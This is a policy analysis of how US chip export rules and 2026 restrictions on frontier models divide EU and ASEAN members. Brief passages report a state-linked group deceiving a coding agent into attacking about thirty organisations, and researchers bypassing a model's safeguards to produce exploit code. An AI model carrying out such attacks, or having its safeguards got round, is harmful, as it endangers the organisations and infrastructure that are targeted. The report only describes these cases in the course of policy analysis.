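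EU governments used the 5G cybersecurity toolbox very unevenly. At the time of an early progress report, summarised in 5G Observatory's *5G cybersecurity toolbox implementation*, most members had no clear plan for reducing their existing dependence on high-risk suppliers. The European Commission's *Commission announces next steps on cybersecurity of 5G networks* noted that by June 2023, 24 members had given their authorities power to restrict suppliers or were preparing to, but only ten had used it. On the day of that announcement, the Commission also declared that national bans on Huawei and ZTE were justified. In March 2026 Bulgaria, Greece and Hungary still had no national framework for high-risk suppliers, and Croatia had only proposed one, according to Cullen International's *National frameworks for high risk suppliers in Europe* (2026).

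Members of the bloc that signed the American declarations were only slightly more likely to have a framework than those that did not. In March 2026, eight of the nine signatories had one, as did fifteen of the other eighteen members. Bulgaria signed in October 2020 and still had no framework more than five years later. Sweden, which had signed no such declaration, excluded both Chinese companies from its 5G networks in October 2020. Having a framework is a crude measure because it does not show how much equipment operators removed, and the signatories were mostly governments that already worried about Russia and wanted American protection. Even so, the comparison does not support the idea that Washington's separate deals caused the uneven application. The cost of replacing equipment and the toolbox's voluntary status are likelier causes.

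In January 2026 the unevenness eventually led the Commission to propose a revised Cybersecurity Act that would make the removal of high-risk suppliers from mobile networks compulsory across the bloc. Euronews (2026) traced the proposal to years of frustration in Brussels with the voluntary approach. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as wanting to "finalise" what many members had begun.

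Some governments doubt that the EU has the power to exclude suppliers at all. Advocate General Ćapeta, an adviser to the Court of Justice, strengthened their case in proceedings that the Estonian operator Elisa brought over Huawei equipment. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) reports that Ćapeta reaffirmed national security as the sole responsibility of the member states.

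### China's forum with central and eastern Europe

China launched a forum with sixteen countries in Warsaw in April 2012. Ten of them were in the EU, and the number rose to twelve after Croatia joined the EU in 2013 and Greece joined the forum in 2019. The Chinese premier met their leaders almost every year and offered loans for roads, railways and power plants, starting with a credit line of $10 billion.

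Western European officials feared that China was buying votes. *Authoritarian Advance* (2018), by Thorsten Benner, Jan Gaspers and colleagues at two Berlin research institutes, concluded that Chinese divide-and-rule tactics had damaged EU unity, above all on human rights, and that some governments adjusted their positions in advance to please Beijing. In 2016 Hungary, Greece and Croatia resisted a strong EU statement after a tribunal rejected China's claims in the South China Sea, and the final text merely acknowledged the ruling. Greece blocked an EU statement at the United Nations on human rights in China in 2017, and Hungary blocked an EU statement on Hong Kong in 2021.

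These episodes do not correspond closely to membership of the forum. Greece used its veto two years before it joined, but a year after a Chinese state company bought control of the port of Piraeus. Croatia had its own reason for caution in 2016, since it had rejected the arbitration in its border dispute with Slovenia. Most of the forum's other EU members backed the common statements, and in March 2021 all 27 EU governments approved sanctions on Chinese officials over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

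The October 2024 vote on tariffs for Chinese electric cars allows a rough comparison between EU members still in the forum and the rest of the EU. Of the nine still in the forum, Bulgaria and Poland voted for the tariffs, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against, and four abstained. As a group, they supported the tariffs less than the rest of the EU did, but Germany, which was never in the forum, also voted against them to protect its carmakers. The tariffs took effect anyway, because opponents needed a qualified majority to stop them.

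China also delivered less than it had promised. Tamás Matura's *Chinese Investment in Central and Eastern Europe* (2021) found that Chinese companies accounted for only a small part of foreign investment in the region. EU members could often get cheaper financing from EU funds, and EU law limited what they could offer China in return. Hungary, for instance, had to hold a public tender for its section of a Chinese-backed railway to Belgrade after the Commission questioned the original arrangement.

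Lithuania left the 17+1, China's forum with Central and Eastern European countries, in May 2021 and called on the EU to deal with China as a group of 27. After Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under its own name, China stopped most Lithuanian imports and pressured companies elsewhere in Europe that used Lithuanian parts. Estonia and Latvia left the forum in August 2022, a few months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made China's close ties with Moscow harder to overlook.

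The EU took China to the World Trade Organization on Lithuania's behalf, then suspended the case in 2024 without a ruling. It also adopted an Anti-Coercion Instrument, which took effect in December 2023. Under it, member governments can decide by qualified majority that an outside country is using trade or investment to force a policy on a member, and the EU can then retaliate. China's forum with Central and Eastern European countries had at most weakened some common EU foreign-policy statements, while its punishment of Lithuania, which had left the forum, brought the other EU members closer together.

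### How closely these cases resemble access to AI

Better access to chips and frontier models is probably worth more to a government than anything on offer in these cases. Visa-free travel matters to millions of voters, and the Czech government's *Prime Minister welcomes abolition of visa obligation for the Czech Republic* (2008) reports that the prime minister called it the greatest achievement his government could attain. But a country without it loses little industry. Operators that gave up Huawei could buy from Ericsson or Nokia, two European companies, whereas nobody in Europe makes a substitute for Nvidia's best chips. The forum offered loans that most EU members could do without. If governments broke with their bloc for visas, they could well do so for compute. Admitting the Czechs to the visa programme took nothing away from the Poles, but if a regional cap on compute made one member's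 gain another's loss, governments would be more likely to act alone.

The supplier's demands in return vary more. In its 5G declarations, Washington asked governments to tighten security, as the EU's toolbox also did, and conditions that protect chips from theft and diversion would be similar. The 2008 visa memoranda are a better precedent for a supplier that wants something the common rules restrict, since Washington sought more passenger data than the EU had agreed to give. China seldom wrote down what it expected of the forum's members, and a government that has to guess what a supplier wants may concede more than the supplier asked for.

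The division of legal powers between the EU and its members strongly shaped each outcome. Foreign-policy statements need unanimity, so Hungary or Greece alone could block one. The 5G toolbox concerned national security, so the EU could only make recommendations, which members could ignore. Power over visa matters was split. The EU controls the common visa list and its members control their police databases, which forced both sides into the twin track of 2008 and the framework agreement of 2026.

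AI access looks most like the visa case, since a member government can bargain for chips on its own but can't bargain over the AI Act that way. The AI Act's weak point is its exclusion for national security, because a government that wanted to please a supplier could describe more of its AI projects as national security. The dispute over the revised Cybersecurity Act suggests that several members would defend a government's right to do this.

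## Tiered chip export rules in Europe and Southeast Asia

Since the start of 2025, the United States has issued two export rules that gave members of the same bloc different access to AI chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put ten EU members in its top group and capped sales to the other seventeen, but four months later the government announced it would not enforce it. A second rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires export licences for chip purchases by four ASEAN members (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) and Brazil. Neither rule required any government to change its AI safety law.

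### The three groups of the 2025 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export licensing, published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before Joe Biden left office. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence for advanced chips sent to any country, but eased that requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries.

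The top group contained eighteen allies. Ten were EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other eight were Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy without a licence once they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The bottom group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the bureau would normally refuse their applications. All other countries were in the middle group. The bureau would normally approve their applications until a country reached a fixed cap, and refuse them after that.

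The top group was limited to countries where the government took measures against diversion and companies were likely to use advanced AI to further the security interests the country shared with the United States. The bureau did not explain how it judged each country. None of the thirteen members that joined the EU in 2004 or later was in the top group, and neither were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. NATO membership did not determine a country's group. Ireland, which is outside the alliance, was in the top group, while Poland, which spent a larger share of its national income on defence than any other NATO member, was in the middle group.

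The cap was 790,000,000 TPP for every country in the middle group, so Malta could buy as much computing power as Poland. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training at the time, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and a country could install about 50,000 of them. Because the cap applied to total computing power rather than the number of chips, it allowed only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

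The cap applied to 2025 to 2027 as a whole, although some accounts describe it as annual. The regulation sets a single cap for those years, counts licensed chips cumulatively from 2025, and describes the cap as a limit on the total installed rather than a new allowance each year. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the same three-year period. However, one sentence in the bureau's explanatory preamble refers to chips licensed "in a given calendar year". Under an annual reading, each country could have bought about 150,000 H100s by the end of 2027, three times the actual limit.

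### How a country or company could exceed the cap

The national cap was only one of several allowances. The H100 figures below are calculated from the TPP limits in the rule.

| Allowance outside the top group | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| National cap with government assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
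| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

A government could as much as double its cap by giving Washington assurances that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. Each government would have negotiated these assurances separately. The offer resembled the bilateral visa memoranda of 2008, except that the maximum reward was known in advance.

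A company could apply to become a "national validated end user", which would let it run large data centres in one named country. Its chips did not count towards that country's cap, and several approved companies could operate in the same country. By 2027 a single approved company could have had more than six times as many chips as the national cap allowed. The bureau set the company limits so that these data centres would stay about twelve months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

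The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists demanding security conditions for approval. They included FedRAMP High, the strictest level of a US government standard for cloud security, and checks on staff, owners and suppliers. The rule also barred ties to the armed forces or intelligence services of embargoed countries. Operators had to stop depending on advanced chips and network equipment from Chinese companies, and had to report joint ventures with Chinese partners.

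Approved companies also had to send the bureau an inventory of their chips and a list of current customers twice a year, and allow inspectors to review records on site. They had to be able to show that the chips had not left the country. The bureau suggested, for example, measuring how quickly a data centre answers a signal from a secure server nearby. Signals take longer to travel farther, so a fast reply shows that the chips cannot be far away.

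None of these conditions required operators to test models for dangerous abilities. They required a credible plan for respecting human rights but did not mention the EU AI Act or any comparable law. The text therefore gave governments that wanted a higher cap a reason to improve their export enforcement, but none to loosen their safety rules.

### A dividing line inside the single market

Goods normally move freely between EU members, but the rule would have restricted the movement of chips. A German company that bought chips without a licence would have had to promise not to pass them to a company based outside the top group unless the bureau agreed, and not to rent such a company enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold for the most advanced closed models. A Polish company's subsidiary in Germany could not have used the licence exemption, because its parent company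 was based outside the top group.

Companies from the top group could also expand more easily, because they could apply for a "universal" status covering data centres almost anywhere, while a company from the middle group needed a separate approval for each country. Universal status still limited where the chips could go. A French cloud company with 100,000 advanced chips could have placed at most 25,000 outside the top group, with no more than 7,000 in any one country. Poland would have competed for those 25,000 chips with Portugal, Romania, India and Brazil.

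The European Commission objected on 13 January 2025, the day the Biden administration announced the rule. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner for trade, expressed concern in a joint statement about the restrictions on some member states and their companies. They argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's economic and security interest. The Commission spoke for all 27 members, including the ten that could still buy freely. But the statement required no sacrifice from those ten governments, so it does not show whether they would have accepted American retaliation on behalf of the other seventeen.

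Poland had taken over the rotating presidency of the EU Council two weeks earlier, and its digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, publicly criticised the decision. The objection was partly about status. Poland was a close military partner of the United States and a major buyer of its weapons, but it ranked below Ireland and Spain.

The cap was far above what Poland's public research centres were using. Helios in Kraków, then the country's fastest supercomputer, has 440 Nvidia processors, each about as powerful as an H100 by the TPP measure. They total about 7 million TPP, less than 1% of the cap, and did not count towards it because they were installed before 2025. Helios indicates only the scale of public research computing, since companies in Poland also owned chips.

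The cap mattered more for what Poland might build later. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories", large data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and Poland and the Baltic states later proposed to host one. A single gigafactory would have needed twice Poland's national cap if the chips were H100s, and more than four times the cap if they were B200s. An approved operator could still have built it by 2027, but only after an American agency had examined the operator's owners, suppliers and customers.

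The division would also have given neither group control over EU legislation, even if every government had voted according to its chip access. Amending the AI Act takes the votes of at least fifteen governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The ten members in the top group have about 70% of the population but are too few, while the seventeen in the middle group have only about 30% of the population. Either group could therefore have blocked an amendment but would have needed votes from the other to pass one.

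### A rule that never took effect in practice

Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. On 13 May the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The bureau said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

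It is unclear how much the European protests contributed. Nvidia and other American companies had also lobbied against the rule, and the new administration was undoing many of its predecessor's policies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions objections from industry and partner governments together. The bureau dropped the caps for everyone, so governments that waited for the Commission got the same result as those that had lobbied Washington on their own.

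Since the bureau never enforced the rule, no EU member lost a shipment because it had reached its cap. The episode can therefore provide evidence of how governments react to being ranked, but not of how they behave when they run short of chips. Even the evidence on ranking covers only four months, when governments could reasonably hope that the next president would change the policy. If no member abandoned a common safety rule in that time, that is weak evidence of what members would do after several years under a binding cap.

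The bureau did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. For a year and a half, the seventeen countries were still in the middle group on paper, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure which parts of the old text remained valid.

### The August 2025 terms for the whole EU

The next American commitment on chips treated all EU members alike. In July 2025 President Donald Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached a trade agreement, and on 21 August the two sides published a joint statement of its terms. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt and maintain technology security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States would "endeavour to facilitate" the exports once those requirements were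 in place.

At about $35,000 a chip, $40 billion would buy more than a million chips, compared with about 850,000 H100s under the AI Diffusion Rule's seventeen national caps combined. But the joint statement only expressed an intention to spend the $40 billion. The Commission does not buy chips for European cloud companies and cannot make them choose an American supplier. The American promise was also loose, since it set no quantity or date.

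The statement made access conditional on security for the bloc as a whole. A member therefore could not improve its own chance of access by offering Washington a separate concession, which would count as defecting alone in the earlier worked model. Members also had a reason to watch one another, because national authorities issue most export licences under the EU's common rules on sensitive technology. One careless authority could let chips leak out and put the arrangement at risk for everyone.

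The chip terms did not cover AI model testing or incident reporting. Elsewhere in the statement, both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. The statement did not mention the AI Act.

Four days later, Trump linked chips to regulation much more directly, threatening in a social media post to impose tariffs and restrict chip exports for countries that kept digital taxes, digital services laws or digital market rules he considered discriminatory towards American companies. The post did not name the AI Act either, but it was a public sign that the United States might use chips to obtain looser digital rules, and neither of the two export rules had given such a sign.

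Such a threat could divide EU members differently than the January 2025 rule did. The main EU laws on digital services and markets apply to all members, so a penalty for those laws would fall on the whole bloc, but individual countries set their own digital taxes. France, Italy and Spain, which were all in the rule's top group, tax the revenues of large digital companies. If Washington restricted chips because of those taxes, some of the countries it had trusted most on security would lose access first.

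### What changed in November 2026

By 2026 American officials worried more about who used chips than about how many each country bought. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could still rent one in a foreign data centre and use it over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this practice. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of the earlier "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order changed the term. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip, and the rule is not limited to systems more capable than people.

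One part of the rule applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. In practice this mainly concerns Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. The 2025 rule would have let a buyer outside the bottom group import more than twice that amount each year as small orders.

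Data centres count together if they share work and data as a single system. An operator that rents Chinese customers 400 H100s in Singapore and another 400 at a linked site in Malaysia is over the threshold, although neither site would be alone. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

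This part of the rule does not sort EU or ASEAN members into groups, so a data centre in Warsaw faces the same threshold as one in Berlin, and one in Manila faces the same threshold as one in Kuala Lumpur.

The other main part sorts countries by requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Chips for companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt from the country requirement if the seller reports the transactions.

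The bureau also warned governments that it would monitor them. If a country tolerates evasion of the rule, the United States may restrict imports from it, impose new licence requirements on chips, or lower its status in the export control system. It may also blacklist the foreign companies and people involved. The 2025 rule offered to raise a government's cap, up to double, in return for better security. The 2026 rule relies more on threats, which in Crawford's theory may unite the governments being threatened. But if ASEAN united in favour of stricter checks on data centres, that would suit the United States.

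The rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the national caps and the controls on the parameters of closed models. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau kept an exemption for companies that make or develop chips, and still claims control over certain foreign-made chips produced with American technology, wherever they are sent. Washington can therefore require a licence for a chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia, even if it never enters the United States.

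### Where the new line runs through ASEAN

Besides naming the five countries, the bureau restored older licence requirements for three existing groups of countries, which Morrison Foerster identifies as Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 covers those under arms embargoes. In 2025, D:1 included Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam. The two rules therefore treat ASEAN's eleven current members as follows.

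| ASEAN members | 2025 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Middle group, with a cap | Licence, but not for US-headquartered companies |
| Laos, Vietnam | Middle group, with a cap | Licence under an older country list |
| Cambodia, Myanmar | Bottom group, normally refused | Licence under an older country list |
| Brunei, the Philippines, Timor-Leste | Middle group, with a cap | No licence based on the country |

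The 2025 rule divided the EU but put nearly all of ASEAN's large economies in the same position. The 2026 rule treats EU members alike, naming none of them, but separates the Philippines from Indonesia and Malaysia. Vietnam's position could change, since it has long asked the United States to take it off the older lists. If the United States agreed, Vietnam would no longer need a licence unless the Commerce Secretary added it by name.

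Countries in a higher tier do not necessarily import more chips. Timor-Leste can import them without a country-based licence but has no large AI data centres, while Singapore, one of Asia's main data-centre hubs, needs a licence. The bureau singled out countries that were already receiving large numbers of chips, because diversion is easiest to hide there. A comparison of AI policies across the two groups would have to account for the size of each country's data-centre industry, which may affect how it regulates AI whatever its tier.

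The exemption for American companies also creates a division within each of the four named countries. Microsoft or Google can bring advanced chips to its data centre in Malaysia without a country-based licence, while a Malaysian operator such as YTL must apply for one. If American companies build what local ones cannot, the country's total computing power may hardly fall, but foreign companies would own more of it. A ministry that wanted its own capacity for testing models might have to rent it from an American company whose models it was supposed to check.

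The 2025 rule had a similar effect, because a company from the top group could expand across borders more easily than one from the middle group. Under both rules, a country's position depends partly on who owns its data centres. Counting all chips in a country as national access would overstate what its government and companies can control.

Members that do not face a country-based licence requirement may try to attract projects meant for their neighbours. The Philippines, for example, could offer investors from outside the United States a quicker way to import chips. It could lose this advantage, because the Commerce Secretary could respond to the resulting rise in imports by adding the country to the list. Loose supervision would make that more likely. The rule therefore gives unlisted members a reason to compete on land, electricity and taxes, and to monitor closely who rents the chips.

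### Responses in Southeast Asia and Brazil

The day after the bureau announced the rule, Singapore's digital and trade ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that officials were discussing the measure with American authorities. The government stressed the country's rule of law and said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws. It has also asked for "trusted access".

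Singapore thus argued that it was a reliable place to send chips, rather than challenging the United States' right to sort countries. A government that makes this case has some interest in being seen as different from its neighbours. If Washington judged Singapore's controls better than Malaysia's, Singapore could gain an exemption while Malaysia stayed on the list. That would resemble the visa cases, in which excluded EU members worked to meet American conditions one at a time. But Singapore did not offer to weaken any AI safety rule, and the bureau had not asked it to.

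On the day the rule took effect, CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026) reported that Indonesia was also reviewing the possible effects. Analysts there warned that the rule could affect investment and data centre operations.

Since July 2025, well before the rule, Malaysia has required a permit to export advanced American AI chips or move them through the country, in an effort to prevent diversion. The November 2026 list still included Malaysia. One possible reason is that a permit for moving chips does not stop a Chinese company from renting them where they are. A government that wants to satisfy Washington now has to know who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers.

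CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) describes the rule as a chance to toughen oversight in the region, although the experts it cites also fear damage to the region's reputation and its plans for AI. But for now, inspectors would look for Chinese customers, not untested models, and each country would answer to Washington instead of following a common ASEAN standard.

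In the first days, news outlets reported separate national responses but no joint ASEAN statement. This is weak evidence of division, because ASEAN decides by consensus and rarely reaches agreement within a week. Its members also have different interests. The four named countries want to leave the list, the three that need no country-based licence have little to complain about, and Myanmar faces restrictions for older reasons. If the members jointly demanded equal access, the Philippines would be giving up a possible advantage over its neighbours.

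Brazil's listing divides Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, in a similar way. Argentina, Bolivia, Paraguay and Uruguay are not on the new country list, so the list requires a licence for chips going to a Brazilian company in São Paulo but not for chips going to an Argentine company in Buenos Aires.

By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for just over two weeks. Governments had had time to issue statements, but ministries had not had time to rewrite AI guidelines, and researchers could not yet tell whether regulators in the listed countries were enforcing existing guidelines less strictly. Even the rule's direct effects were still uncertain, because governments and companies could send the bureau comments until 19 January 2027 and data centres with Chinese customers had most of their 90 days left.

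Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, reports that American and Chinese technology companies have pledged billions of dollars for data centres in Southeast Asia. The US crackdown on chip exports could end this boom, according to Garekar (2026) in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Further restrictions may follow, because American lawmakers want to include several export controls in the annual defence bill, according to Wen.

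## Restricted access to frontier models in 2026

The American chip rules named the countries in each group, so a government could look up its position. No comparable list existed in 2026 for the most capable American AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI alone decided who could use them until June, when the US government began to decide as well. Britain's testers and companies in several EU countries got access before the EU's own institutions did.

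### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown security flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic gave it only to about 50 organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the organisations. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

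Most early users of Mythos were American. Britain's AI Security Institute could also test the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only a few countries could run evaluations at first. The EU institutions could not run them. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member governments demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and public bodies use daily. No European institution could see those findings, according to the technology news site The Next Web.

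Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. At about the same time, OpenAI offered the EU access to a new model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying that the EU would obtain Anthropic's Mythos if necessary once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. A rival's offer and a legal threat put much more pressure on a company than on a foreign government that can restrict both companies at once.

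At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that this was only an offer and that the two sides still had to agree on terms for secure access.

### Which EU members came first

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, relying on the Financial Times, names fourteen of the countries. Seven are EU members: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. All seven were in the top group of the January 2025 chip rule. The list includes none of the seventeen EU members that the rule capped, and no ASEAN members.

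The striking overlap doesn't show that anyone reused the old chip list. The fourteen names are incomplete, and they include India and Switzerland, which the 2025 rule had put in the middle group. Large economies have more of the power, water and telecoms companies that Anthropic wanted to reach, which would favour Germany over Malta without any political judgement. But economic size doesn't fully explain the list, since Poland is missing even though its economy is larger than Belgium's or Sweden's.

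Anthropic picked the partners after weeks of work with the US government and others, and each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting Mythos. Access belonged to organisations, so if a French electricity company scans its own software with the model, the French government does not learn from that how dangerous the model is. A regulator in Paris may be no better informed than one in Warsaw.

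### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

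Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered a Canadian employee of Anthropic in San Francisco as well as a customer in Warsaw. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and the platforms could not prevent the shutdown.

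The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the legal basis in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department relied on two powers:

- Under the Export Control Reform Act, it can impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Under its own regulations, it can tell a company that particular exports need a licence because there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

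The department had often sent "is-informed" letters to chip companies, usually about specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The second power concerns a short list of countries, but the department used it to require licences worldwide. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

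Doubts about the legal basis did little to help the allies, because Anthropic complied within hours and a lawsuit takes months. A foreign ministry that lost access also had no contract or treaty to enforce against the US government.

### The security case for restriction

The government did not publish its reasons for restricting these models, but there is a serious case for doing so. Stanciuc notes that Mythos found flaws in classified US systems within hours during a government test. An attacker can also use such a model remotely, without owning chips or copying its parameters, and controls on chips do not prevent this. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state deceived the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded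 and the main account of them comes from Anthropic itself. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, American officials suspected that Chinese entities could use American models to attack critical infrastructure in the United States.

Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept Mythos's abilities from Fable's users. If someone had found a general way around them, anyone with an account could have used a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. A government can reasonably want a product stopped while experts find out whether that has happened.

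The evidence behind this order was weaker. Amazon researchers had gotten Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but by its account, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and found both extremely strong. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to it doing so without a transparent legal process and over a narrow bypass of a kind that every developer's safeguards allow.

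Nationality is also a poor way to judge who is dangerous. The 2025 attackers used ordinary commercial accounts, and a spy can evade a nationality rule more easily than a hospital can. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that domestic regulation would work better. Because the order initially made no exception for allies, it also shut out the British testers who had just spent weeks looking for ways to bypass the safeguards. This made the safeguards harder to check, which is difficult to justify on security grounds.

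### What became of the "trusted partners" talks

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries talked with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about letting "trusted partners" use the restricted models, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post based on diplomatic sources. One diplomat said these partners could be countries or companies.

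France, Germany and Italy are the only EU members in the G7, so the other 24 depended on the EU's representatives at the summit. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the leaders and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that both sides would gain if Europeans could safely use the best models. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* reports that EU officials, including some from ENISA, planned to meet Anthropic in San Francisco the next day.

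Lutnick issued a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first. It exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter kept the phrase "trusted partners" from Evian, but Anthropic described the approved partners as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

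On 30 June, after 18 days, the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 was available only to the approved American organisations. Glasswing's other partners had to wait while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

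The return of Fable removed the most urgent reason for a G7 deal, and the talks apparently produced no lasting guarantee. A week later the Commission was still complaining that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determined who got frontier models, and in August Woodward and Rogoyski advised allies to keep seeking standing assurances. The United States did get firm promises from Anthropic, which agreed to give American agencies earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for testing. The company made no equivalent promise to any other government, although it hoped the arrangement could become a template for international coordination. The gap between American and European testers therefore probably widened in June, even though ordinary European customers regained service.

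### Government approval of the partner lists

President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that was much milder than the letter to Anthropic. It directed federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. It did not authorise compulsory licences, according to the trade publication Compliance Week.

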